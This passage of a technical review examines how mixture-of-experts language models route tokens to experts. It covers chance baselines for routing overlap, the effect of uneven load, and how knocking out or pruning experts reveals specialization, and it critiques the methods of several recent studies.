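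| Concept | Different experts | Same experts | Depends on the text |
| Nothing (one expert takes every token) | Same experts | Same experts | Same experts |

When experts align with concepts, neighbouring tokens may or may not share an expert. For example, an expert for closing brackets may process only one token at a time, while the several tokens of a disease name may all go to the same expert.

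To test whether a router responds to meaning, we also need a control pair in which the word keeps its meaning, such as "muddy river bank" and "grassy river bank". Showing that the router sends two different meanings of "bank" to different experts is not enough, because a random router would do the same.

### Overlap expected by chance

Suppose two tokens use the expert sets A and B, with k experts each. The two usual measures are

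top-k overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two tokens are each routed to eight experts (k = 8) and share four of them, their top-k overlap is 4/8, or 50%, and their Jaccard similarity is 4/12, or 33%. Some studies check only whether the tokens share at least one expert.

All three measures are above zero for random routing. Suppose a layer has eight experts, k is 2, and the first token uses experts 1 and 2. If the second token picks two experts at random, its first pick misses both with probability 6/8, and its second then misses with probability 5/7. The chance of sharing at least one expert is therefore 1 − (6/8 × 5/7), or 46%. For N experts the general formula is

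P(at least one shared) = 1 − C(N − k, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected top-k overlap is simpler. Each of the second token's experts has a probability of k/N of being in the first token's set, so the expected number of shared experts is k²/N and the expected overlap is k/N.

| Experts / selected | At least one shared | Top-k overlap | Jaccard similarity |
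|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 2 | 46% | 25% | 0.18 |
| 64 / 8 | 68% | 12.5% | 0.07 |
| 128 / 8 | 41% | 6.3% | 0.03 |
| 256 / 8 | 23% | 3.1% | 0.02 |

### How uneven load raises the baseline

These figures assume that every expert is equally likely to run. With k = 1 and loads p_1, ..., p_N, two unrelated tokens both go to expert i with probability p_i², so they share an expert with probability Σ p_i². For four experts, this probability is 0.25 if the load is even and 0.52 if the loads are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The less balanced model therefore looks about twice as consistent, even if neither router responds to meaning.

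For larger k, the top-k overlap expected by chance, as a fraction of k, is k · Σ f_i², where f_i is expert i's share of all assignments. In Hou and Yurtsever's OLMoE checkpoint, the busiest expert processed about 78% of code tokens. Even if the other 63 experts split the remaining assignments equally, two unrelated code tokens would share 1.44 of their 8 experts on average (18%), compared with 1 (12.5%) under even load.

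A common correction rescales the overlap so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

corrected overlap = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Olson and colleagues use this formula, which has the same form as Cohen's κ, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. But they set chance to k/N, which assumes even load. With loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, a router whose choices don't depend on meaning would get a corrected score of (0.52 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.36, when it should get 0. Using k · Σ f_i² as the chance value fixes this. Another way to estimate chance is to pair each token with random tokens from other documents in the same sample and measure their overlap. This also works for the "at least one" measure, which depends on which experts tend to run together as well as on their loads.

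Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts*, use a similar correction for the second question. They cluster tokens by meaning with a separate language encoder, then score each router by the normalized mutual information between a token's cluster and its top expert, minus a shuffled baseline that keeps every expert's load the same. Their router, which draws on earlier layers and nearby tokens, scored 0.143, while three other routers scored between 0.001 and 0.077. The correction doesn't control for token identity, so a router that uses only token identity could also score well.

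The balancing scope also affects consistency within a text. With k = 1, the average overlap over all pairs of tokens in a sequence, including each token paired with itself, is Σ f_i², where f_i is measured over that sequence. Exact balance within the sequence fixes this average at 1/N, so if neighbouring tokens share experts more often than this, distant tokens must share them less often.

### Neighbouring tokens in Mixtral

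*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) measures how often consecutive tokens use the same expert. Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers with eight experts each, and every layer routes each token to two of them (k = 2). The table gives the range of this frequency across eight parts of the Pile, including arXiv papers, GitHub code and Wikipedia.

| Layer | Same first-choice expert | At least one shared expert |
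|---|---|---|
| First | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| Middle | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| Last | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |
| Chance with even load | 12.5% | 46.4% |

Mild load imbalance could explain the repetition in the first layer. If half the experts were first choice a third more often than average and the other half a third less often, unrelated tokens would have the same first choice 13.9% of the time. The middle layer would need much more imbalance. To reach 25% through load alone, one expert would have to be the first choice for about 46% of tokens, assuming the other seven split the rest equally. Load imbalance therefore probably doesn't explain most of the repetition in the middle layer.

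Jiang and colleagues found very similar expert use for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, so consistent routing doesn't necessarily mean that experts specialize in subjects. However, the several tokens making up a word such as "Question" often went to the same expert, as did the indentation in code. Comparing the routing of neighbouring tokens with that of tokens 100 positions apart in the same document would help separate these local effects from a preference shared by the whole document.

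### N-gram expertise in DBES

Wang and colleagues' *DBES* benchmark extends the idea to longer runs with "n-gram expertise", the share of windows of n consecutive tokens in which at least one expert is active for all n tokens. For n = 2 this is the "at least one shared" measure, so random routing gives 41% for the Qwen3 models, which select 8 of 128 experts, and 23% for DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256.

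The published two-token scores are lower than these baselines, ranging from 17% to 32% for the Qwen3 models across the nine datasets and averaging 20% for DeepSeek-R1. Scores below random are possible, for example if experts nearly always run in fixed groups, but a second inconsistency suggests that the calculation didn't follow the definition. *DBES* also reports a score for groups of experts, which counts windows where every token uses the same group. Two tokens that share an expert also share its group, so the group score can't be lower than the single-expert score. For DeepSeek-R1, however, the group score is 12% and the single-expert score is 20%.

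The code may have counted only one expert per token, as a formula in the paper's appendix does. If so, chance under even load would be below 1%, and the same scores would be far above chance. The published numbers are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which calculation produced them.

For ten-token windows, the scores range from about 0.1% to 1.7%. *DBES* interprets them as evidence of learned consistency because they are far above a random baseline of Σ p_e^n, where p_e is the observed probability that expert e is active. Using the observed load is right, because even one busy expert can raise the baseline into the range of these scores. If half of all tokens used an expert, independently of each other, it would be active throughout 0.1% of ten-token windows. If 66% did, it would be active throughout 1.6%.

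Long runs of the same expert can persist even when the load is exactly even within each sequence, although Wang and colleagues suggest that load balancing may break them up. With 128 experts and k = 8, a router could use experts 1 to 8 for the first sixteenth of a sequence, experts 9 to 16 for the next, and so on. In nearly every ten-token window of a long sequence, all ten tokens would then use the same eight experts.

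### The same word in different contexts

An influential early study concluded that context hardly affects routing. In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained open models with up to 34 billion parameters and examined which experts processed each token. Tokens such as "ed" and "an" each went to a few fixed experts in all kinds of text, a pattern the paper calls "context-independent specialization". One expert's most frequent tokens included "have", "has" and "had", and another's included "can", "will" and "would". A third expert appeared to specialize in code and mathematics because the router often sent it "=" and line breaks.

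Some of these tokens are a weak test. The token "ed", for example, has much the same function in "preferred" as in "walked", so a router that followed grammatical concepts would also treat the two alike. The token "an" is a better test, since it can be an article or the start of "another".

The finding also doesn't hold for every model. Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral, which they thought had probably been initialized from a trained dense model. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) attributes the OpenMoE result to insufficient training. The eight-billion-parameter OpenMoE model did score only 26.2% on MMLU, barely above chance, but this explanation doesn't address why DeepSeek-MoE showed the same pattern.

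Consistency across contexts is different from the stability of routing during training. OLMoE measures that stability as router saturation, the share of a token's k experts at an earlier checkpoint that match its experts at the end of training, with the text held fixed. Xue and colleagues found that routing for "ed" and "an" hardly changed between checkpoints, even after they cut the share of code in the training data and changed the training objective. Early saturation doesn't show whether the router uses context, because a hash router is fully saturated from the first step and a router that follows concepts could also settle early. With bias-based balancing, saturation can fall while the router's weights stay the same, because changing the biases can switch the experts chosen for tokens with nearly tied scores.

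Olson and colleagues tested more carefully whether routing depends on a word's meaning. They used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, either in the same sense or in different senses, as with "carry" in carrying camping gear and in sound that carries over water. Each prompt asked the model to define the word in its context and supplied the start of an answer, ending with that word. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and five smaller models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families.

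In all six models, words with the same sense shared more experts on average than words with different senses. The difference was largest in the middle layers, and the pattern was clearest in DeepSeek-R1. But the average difference was only a few hundredths on the corrected scale from 0 to 1, and words with different senses still shared far more experts than expected by chance. Token identity and the identical surrounding wording evidently had a larger effect than the word's sense.

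A second experiment replaced one word in a sentence with a word of either similar or different meaning, for example changing "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" to "splendid" or "notable". In every model, replacements that kept the meaning shared more experts with the original word than replacements that changed it. Together, the two experiments suggest that routing partly aligns with concepts, since expert selection varied with meaning both when the token stayed the same and when it changed.

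Sentences that use a word in the same sense may also have more similar topics, which could confound the sense experiment. Measuring the overlap at another word in the same prompts would show how much of the effect comes from the topic.

Uneven load affects comparisons of effect size between models, though it is not a serious problem when comparing the two conditions within one model. Suppose a model has 256 experts and k = 8, and four of each token's eight experts are always the same. Only the other four can vary with meaning, so any difference in overlap is half as large as it would be if all eight varied. Correcting with the actual load restores most of the difference, while correcting with k/N leaves the halved difference almost unchanged. Olson and colleagues found that larger models generally had stronger effects, but this trend needs to be checked against load.

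### The "bank" test

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, report a much larger effect of context. They compared the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", using a small model that has 1,024 experts per layer and selects four in each of three successive rounds. The Jaccard similarities between the experts selected in the two contexts were 14.3%, 14.3% and 33.3%. They describe the first figure as routing through 86% different experts and conclude that routing is "genuinely semantic".

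Those similarities correspond to one shared expert out of four in the first two rounds and two in the third. With 1,024 experts and even load, two random sets of four would share at least one expert only 1.6% of the time. The overlap is therefore small but far above chance, so something common to both uses of "bank" still influences the routing. Ternovtsii and Bilak note that the shared experts mostly handle function words.

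The test also uses only one pair of phrases and has no control in which "bank" keeps its meaning. If "muddy river bank" and "grassy river bank" also shared only one expert in four, the low overlap would reflect general sensitivity to surrounding words rather than a response to the two senses. The knockout experiments address a separate question, which is what individual experts do.

### Similar vectors and similar experts

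*The Myth of Expert Specialization* offers a simple account of when tokens share experts. If W is the router's weight matrix, the raw scores for two token vectors x and y can differ only by a limited amount:

‖Wx − Wy‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x − y‖

Similar vectors therefore get similar scores. Dissimilar vectors can too, because W can discard the directions in which they differ. Wang and colleagues confirmed both points in five models, using a tighter version of this bound. In gpt-oss-20b, they also compared "apple" in everyday text and in code, and the same six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. Overlap was high in the first layer and fell in later layers, as expected if attention gradually adds context to each token's vector.

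Similar router scores can still lead to different experts, because a tiny change can reverse a near tie for the last place in the top k. In one test on 50,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 most important of the 2,048 directions in the token vectors. The highest-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth changed for more than 40% of tokens. Ordinary overlap measures count a change in the first expert the same as a change in the sixth, so reporting the overlap of first choices as well is useful.

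### Whole solutions and the 60% overlap

The same paper compared routing across whole texts by running solutions that 60 models had written to 30 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, it found the smallest set of experts that together received 80% of the assignments, then calculated the Jaccard similarity between sets. The sets for solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, roughly the same as those for solutions to different problems by one model. The sets for repeated solutions to one problem by one model overlapped more.

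The 60% figure has no chance baseline, which would depend heavily on load. If each set contains a fraction s of the experts, two random sets have a Jaccard similarity of about s / (2 − s). When load is nearly even, it takes about 80% of the experts to cover 80% of the assignments, and random sets of that size would have a similarity of about 67%. If half the experts cover 80% of the assignments, the similarity would be only about 33%. So 60% could be below chance in one model and well above it in another. Unlike the baseline for pairs of tokens, this one rises as load becomes more even.

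The ranking of the three conditions is still informative because all three use the same measure and the same kind of text. It suggests that a model's writing style affects expert use about as much as the particular problem does. Some experts could still specialize in mathematical concepts, since different problems share many concepts and a total over thousands of tokens doesn't show where each concept occurs.

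### Prompts and responses

Expert use on a prompt can also be a poor guide to expert use on the response. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, another mixture-of-experts model, pairs of requests that differed in one respect, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain or mathematical language, or to solve a competition problem in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical while the model read the two prompts. During the response, it stayed similar for some pairs but diverged sharply for others, and the prompt alone didn't show which pairs would diverge.

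The similarity measure was the cosine between the two texts' expert loads. For long texts, its chance value is close to 1, because a router that ignores content gives every text the same loads. High similarity on the prompts could therefore come from similar wording or from a router that doesn't distinguish the requests.

In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b routed even an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon to nearly identical experts until it started its answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that these layers were preparing the standard opening of the model's responses, and they found no comparable effect in an ERNIE model without that structured reasoning format. A study of balancing schemes that measures routing only on prompts could miss specialization that appears in responses. Running every model on the same prewritten responses would avoid this and keep differences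 in what the models write from affecting the comparison.

### What the load-balancing proof assumes

*The Myth of Expert Specialization* also includes a proof about how a load-balancing loss changes the router. It writes each token's vector as x_i = μ + ξ_i, where μ is a component that all tokens share and ξ_i is what distinguishes token i. The loss is the squared distance between the router's average scores and an even split:

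loss = ‖average of softmax(W·x_i) − 1/N‖²

When raw scores are small, softmax is nearly linear, so the ξ_i terms average out and only W·μ affects the loss. Minimizing the loss therefore requires μ to add the same amount to every expert's raw score, which means μ has no effect on which expert is chosen. For example, if μ adds 0.2 to the first of two experts' raw scores and nothing to the second's, their average softmax scores are about 0.55 and 0.45, instead of the equal averages that minimize the loss.

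This could help explain why a narrow balancing scope suppresses domain specialization. In a batch of pure code, μ includes the features that code tokens share, so the loss pushes the router to ignore them. In a batch of mixed text, μ contains only what all the domains share. The router can still use differences between tokens within the batch, but these may reflect token identity or meaning, so the proof doesn't predict whether consistency across contexts will rise or fall.

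The proof simplifies by assuming that raw scores are close to zero, that the distinguishing parts average to zero, and that the router minimizes only the balancing loss. It also balances average scores instead of the usual product of scores and token counts. A trained router also has to predict text and often has decisive scores, so Wang and colleagues expect it to weaken the shared component rather than remove it.

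The evidence from trained models is suggestive but confounded. Routers in gpt-oss-20b, which used a balancing loss, suppressed the main shared direction in deeper layers, while routers in Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which used bias-based balancing, did not. The balancing scheme could plausibly explain this difference, because a bias can offset a constant preference for some experts without any change to the router's weights. But the two bias-based models also used the Muon optimizer, whereas gpt-oss-20b used AdamW. In Trinity Mini, token vectors also didn't become more alike with depth, so its router had less of a shared component to suppress. Training otherwise identical models with the same optimizer, one with the loss and one with the bias, would separate the effect of the balancing scheme from that of the optimizer.

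## What removing an expert shows

The metrics so far describe which inputs an expert receives, but not whether the model needs that expert to process them well. Researchers can test this by removing the expert from a trained model and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. The knockout effect of expert e on domain d is

Δ(e,d) = loss on d without e − loss on d with e

Suppose removing an expert raises the loss on code from 1.00 to 1.30 nats per token, and the loss on law from 2.00 to 2.05. Its knockout effects are then 0.30 on code and 0.05 on law. Knockout effects can be defined the same way for concepts.

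A selectivity score compares the effect on d with the effect on other inputs. The simplest version subtracts the average effect on the other domains, which gives 0.25 for code in this example. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) instead requires the largest effect on any other domain to be at most a third of the effect on d. The expert in the example would pass, because 0.05 / 0.30 is about 0.17.

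### How to remove an expert

The result depends on what happens to the tokens that would have used the expert. Take a token with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 for four experts, with k = 2. For simplicity, let each expert's output be a single number: 2 for expert 1, 1 for expert 2 and 2 for expert 3. The intact layer outputs 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. There are three common ways to remove expert 1:

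| Method | Calculation | Layer output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero its output | 0.3 × 1 | 0.3 |
| Zero its output and rescale the remaining weight | 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 |
| Send the token to the next expert | 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the softmax covers only the three remaining experts, which doubles their scores.

Zeroing an expert's output measures how much the model relies on the expert when nothing takes its place. It also shrinks the layer's output, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers vectors of an unusual size. Rescaling avoids most of that problem and tests whether the other selected experts are enough without it. Sending the token to the next expert tests whether the layer contains a substitute, which is what an engineer who wants to delete the expert needs to know. In a model with bias-based balancing, the biases help choose the next expert, so studies should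 report whether they left the biases on.

### Load times effect

Let s be the share of tokens that an expert processes, which is k times its load. Its knockout effect on a whole corpus is roughly

Δ(e) ≈ s × (average rise in loss on the tokens it processes)

A busy generalist can therefore outrank a rare specialist:

| Expert | Share of tokens | Rise per processed token, nats | Whole-corpus effect, nats |
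|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 40% | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Specialist | 0.5% | 2.00 | 0.010 |

Load balancing directly changes an expert's share, s. If a new balancing scheme cut the generalist's share to 12.5% without changing what the expert does for each token, its knockout effect would fall from 0.020 to about 0.006. A researcher who looked only at the knockout effect might conclude that the expert's function had changed.

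The same problem affects selectivity. Compare two experts:

| Expert | Code: share × rise | Law: share × rise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% × 0.10 = 0.030 | 5% × 0.10 = 0.005 |
| B | 10% × 0.30 = 0.030 | 10% × 0.05 = 0.005 |

Experts A and B have the same knockout effects and the same selectivity. Expert A is selective because the router sends it more code, which I(E;D) would also detect. Expert B receives equal shares of code and law but has a larger effect on each code token it processes, which I(E;D) would miss. If every sequence has one domain and its tokens are spread exactly evenly across experts, only B's kind of selectivity is possible. Comparisons between balancing schemes therefore need both the share of each domain's tokens that an expert receives and its effect per processed token.

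The split is approximate because removing an expert also affects tokens that it never processed. Later tokens attend to the changed vectors, and their own routing may change in later layers. An exact version adds (1 − s) times the average rise on all other tokens. If removing the rare specialist raised the loss on those tokens by just 0.01 nats, its whole-corpus effect would double to about 0.020. Researchers can avoid this spillover by zeroing the expert at one token and measuring the loss only there, but they then miss any effect the expert has on later tokens.

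### Whether routing statistics predict the effect

Engineers often shrink models by deleting the experts that the router selects least or that have the smallest outputs, assuming that these statistics indicate how much an expert matters. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested this assumption one token at a time in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

They used four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, the average size of its output, how much its activations vary, and its average router score when selected. At each of 200 positions in Wikipedia text, they zeroed the expert that ranked highest on a statistic among those the router had selected. They then restored it, zeroed the lowest-ranked one, and compared the two increases in loss. Repeating this for five layers in each model gave 60 combinations of statistic and layer.

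No statistic reliably predicted which expert mattered more. The average difference was always less than 0.23 standard deviations, and its direction often changed between layers.

As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by the router's score for each token. They found one significant difference, of 0.231 standard deviations, in OLMoE's last layer, and concluded that the test was sensitive enough to detect a real effect. But they judged the control more leniently than the four statistics, for which they required two significance tests to agree. They dismissed a difference of 0.222 in Qwen because it failed the second test, but the control result also fails that test at its own corrected threshold (p = 0.019 against 0.01). The audit is therefore good evidence that the four statistics predict little at the level of single tokens, but weak evidence that the router's score for the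 token predicts more.

The audit also leaves out load, because it compares only experts that the router has already selected. How often the router selects an expert could still predict the effect of deleting that expert from the whole model, since the effect grows with the number of tokens the expert processes. Engmann and colleagues therefore don't claim that deleting rarely used experts fails in practice.

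### Removing most of a token's experts

In a second experiment, they zeroed up to seven of the eight experts that OLMoE had selected for a token, starting with the highest router scores. They did this in one layer at a time, at 500 positions per setting. The table gives the average rise in loss in nats, with layers numbered from 0 to 15:

| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
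|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

Even in layer 15, removing seven experts raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats at the median position. The average increase of 0.431 nats comes mostly from a minority of positions with much larger increases. At the worst 5% of positions, the loss rose by about 2.6 nats or more, which contributes at least 0.13 nats to the average. Researchers should therefore report how knockout effects vary across tokens as well as the mean, especially when looking for rare specialists.

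Later layers may be able to compensate for damage in earlier ones, but no layer follows layer 15. Zeroing an expert in layer 15 also changes the token's vector about 41 times as much as zeroing one in layer 0. Engmann and colleagues argue that many methods of choosing experts to delete seem to work because redundancy in the earlier layers means almost any choice does little harm. That is plausible, but the experiment damaged only one layer at one token, and deleting experts from every layer for all tokens could do far more harm.

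### Knockouts after training on repeated text

In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) used knockouts to study the effect of repeating the same text many times in training. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed and varied the amount of unique text. After training, they zeroed each expert in turn, without rescaling the other weights, and measured the loss on 16,384 tokens of web text. Increasing the number of passes over the data from one to 32 multiplied the median knockout effect by 1.1 in models with 16 experts per layer and by 2.3 in models with 128.

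Jha and colleagues call this a rise in specialization, but they didn't compare domains, so it is safer to say that the models came to depend more on individual experts. This dependence was not a sign of better models, since with 64 experts the loss on held-out web text rose from 4.61 after one pass to 6.05 after 32. Dropout, which sets random values to zero during training, reduced both the overfitting and the median knockout effect.

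They also found smaller knockout effects in models with more experts, which they interpret as less specialization. Differences in load could produce this result by themselves. With k = 4, the average expert processes 25% of tokens in a layer of 16 experts, but only about 3% in a layer of 128. If the effect per processed token were the same, the knockout effect in the larger layer would be one-eighth as large. The comparison between one pass and 32 passes is more reliable because the number of experts stays the same and load imbalance showed no clear trend with repetition. All the models used the same weight for the balancing loss, so the study doesn't compare balancing schemes.

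### Knockouts of single experts

Removing one expert can sharply change a particular prediction. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested this in their small model, where each expert reads one direction in a token's vector and writes along one direction. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", zeroing one expert lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%.

Blocking the router from selecting an expert for time words lowered the probability of such words by 33.7% on relevant prompts, and blocking one for place names lowered theirs by 23.2%. Blocking experts for numbers and for linking words such as "Moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts. Removing an expert that processes no tokens in the test has no effect, even if that expert might matter on other prompts.

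Blocking random experts had no effect either, but this is a weak control. The model uses only 12 of the 1,024 experts in each layer for each token, so a random expert has about a 1% chance of being used. A better control would block a different expert that the router selects for the same prompts.

*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) used that kind of control and found a much smaller effect. The study compared removing one expert linked to a concept, such as religion or clock times, with removing a matched expert not linked to it. Across 64 prompts per concept, removing the linked expert caused no reliable extra drop in the model's performance on the concept. The model may have compensated for the missing expert. For clock times, the test also had little room to show an effect, because the model already gave the concept's tokens a probability of 99.98%.

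### Removing groups of experts

Salomone and colleagues tested larger groups of experts in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters, 128 experts per layer and k = 8. For each of six kinds of text, they chose the 16 experts that the model used most disproportionately for that kind of text. They fixed these "families" before running any knockouts, then blocked each family so that its tokens went to other experts.

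The table gives the rise in loss, measured in nats. The random threshold is the mean effect of removing 16 random experts, plus two standard deviations. The next column compares languages only with other languages, and skills only with other skills.

| Family | Effect on its own text | Random threshold | Largest effect on other text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
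| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics meet the one-third rule, but only Arabic still does after allowing for sampling error. Spanish passes by 0.002 nats and code fails by 0.009, so the number of families counted as "selective" depends heavily on the cutoff.

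The random sets show that removing any 16 experts does some harm, but they match the families only in size. A random set would process about an eighth of the Arabic assignments, while the Arabic family probably processes much more. Some of the larger effect of removing the Arabic family may therefore come from its higher load.

How Salomone and colleagues built the families may also have hidden some specialization. They appear to have chosen 16 expert numbers and blocked those numbers in every layer, although expert numbers don't correspond between layers. Choosing experts separately for each layer might have produced more selective families. They also checked their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the result they report for that model is about routing overlap, not knockouts.

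The measured effect of a removal also depends on the outcome chosen. Removing the code family raised the loss on code, but in a small test of 60 programming problems, the model solved as many as before. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* instead removed the individual neurons most important for code across all experts. This lowered scores on two programming benchmarks to 0.40% or less in all six models tested, while removing the same number of unimportant neurons lowered them by at most five points. A skill may therefore depend on particular neurons scattered across many experts. The result shows that the models need these neurons for code, but some of them also matter for other domains.

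Another useful control is to remove experts that the same method chose for a different target. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looked for the experts a model relies on to answer individual factual questions. Removing experts identified for other questions disrupted answers only 2–3 percentage points more often than removing random experts. Removing the experts identified for the question itself disrupted answers far more often, which suggests that the method's selections were specific to the question.

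### Useless experts and experts with substitutes

A small knockout effect can mean that an expert contributes little, or that other experts can do the same job. Removing experts in pairs can distinguish these cases:

| Experts removed | Rise in loss, nats |
|---|---|
| A | 0.01 |
| B | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 |
| A and B | 0.30 |
| A and C | 0.02 |

Experts A and B can substitute for each other, while removing C adds little in either case. Testing all pairs takes a lot of compute, since a layer of 64 experts has 2,016 pairs. Comparing two ways of removing a single expert takes less and is a good first step. If zeroing an expert does much more harm than sending its tokens to the next expert, the next expert is a good substitute.

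Balancing could create substitutes by splitting one expert's work between two copies. Suppose an expert processes 25% of tokens, and a stricter balancing scheme leads the model to learn two identical experts that process 12.5% each. Zeroing one copy does about half as much harm as zeroing the original expert. If the other copy is the router's next choice, rerouting the tokens there does almost no harm. Each knockout effect is smaller even though the model has lost no ability.

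Dai and colleagues used group removal to study redundancy when they introduced DeepSeekMoE in 2024. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (Omi, Sen and Farhadi, 2025) describes the test as dropping the top fraction of experts and measuring how much performance falls. A larger fall suggests that the remaining experts are poorer substitutes. But it could also mean that the router gives more weight to its top choices, so comparisons between models should also report those weights.

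Shuffling experts tests whether they are interchangeable. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) randomly permuted the expert numbers in every layer, so that tokens generally went to the wrong experts. Perplexity rose by 237% in PathMoE, a design in which each block of four consecutive layers shares one router, and by 5,328% in an ordinary model. (The text prints the second figure as 5.328%, but the stated 22.5-fold difference fits only 5,328%.) The difference is smaller in loss, which rose by about 1.2 nats in PathMoE and 4.0 in the ordinary model.

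Gu and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness in PathMoE. It could also mean that PathMoE's experts are more alike, since shuffling identical experts would do no harm. The balancing loss may also explain the difference, because the ordinary model used one and PathMoE did not. The team also trained each design with and without the loss, so shuffling the experts in all four models would separate the effect of the design from that of the loss.

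### Keeping only a few experts

Knockouts test whether an expert is necessary, while deleting all but a few experts tests whether those few are sufficient. *EMO* compared its model with a standard one that had the same architecture and training data. For each MMLU subject, it used a small set of examples to choose which experts to keep. With 25% of the experts kept, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point in EMO and 10 in the standard model. With 12.5% kept, it fell by about 3 and 15 points, respectively.

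EMO's training explains much of this difference. It restricts each document to a pool of experts whose size varies at random, so the model learns to predict text without the experts outside the pool. The result shows that training can produce groups of experts that work without the rest, but not how balancing affects those groups, because the document pools are the main difference between the two models.

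### Evidence on balancing schemes

Few, if any, published studies have run knockouts on language models that differ only in how they balance load. Omi and colleagues compared the usual balancing loss with one that pushes the router's weight vectors for different experts towards being orthogonal, in models with 32 experts per layer and k = 4. They chose to measure how similar the experts' outputs were instead of running knockouts, partly because of the compute that knockouts require.

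Omi and colleagues' score is the average cosine similarity between the outputs of every pair of experts on the same tokens. In their larger model, the score in the lowest-scoring layer was 0.024 under the usual loss and 0.003 under the new one. Perplexity was also lower with the new loss, at 8.30 compared with 8.52. They conclude that the usual loss makes experts more redundant.

However, an average over all pairs can hide a lot of redundancy. If 32 experts consisted of 16 identical pairs, and outputs from different pairs were orthogonal, the average similarity would be only 16/496, or 0.032, even though every expert would have a perfect substitute. The score also includes each expert's output on tokens that the router would never send to it. Reporting each expert's similarity to its closest match, on tokens that either of them processes, would be more informative.

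*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (Candocia, Varma and Davenport, 2026) reports the effect of deleting experts from models that differed in balancing. The models were simple, with 16 experts each, and were trained on artificial data from six clusters, each with its own linear rule. Models trained without a penalty for uneven use relied mostly on about six experts and worked nearly as well after the rest were deleted. Strongly balanced models needed nearly all 16.

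Part of this difference comes from failed training. Strong penalties cut the share of runs that fitted the data from 85–100% to 25–45%, and the pruning results average over all runs, including the failed ones. Candocia and colleagues also kept the experts with the largest learned weights, but this ranking is nearly arbitrary when balancing makes the weights similar. If each cluster had two or three of the 16 experts, six experts chosen at random would cover all six clusters only 4% of the time. The balanced models could therefore contain many duplicate experts and still perform badly after pruning. Keeping one expert from each cluster would test this.

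For language models, a direct test could use the models that Hou and Yurtsever trained with different balancing methods. Each model has 1,024 experts, so zeroing them one at a time would take 1,024 passes over the test text per model. Another 1,024 passes, with each removed expert's tokens sent to the next-ranked expert instead, would show whether stronger balancing had left more experts with substitutes.
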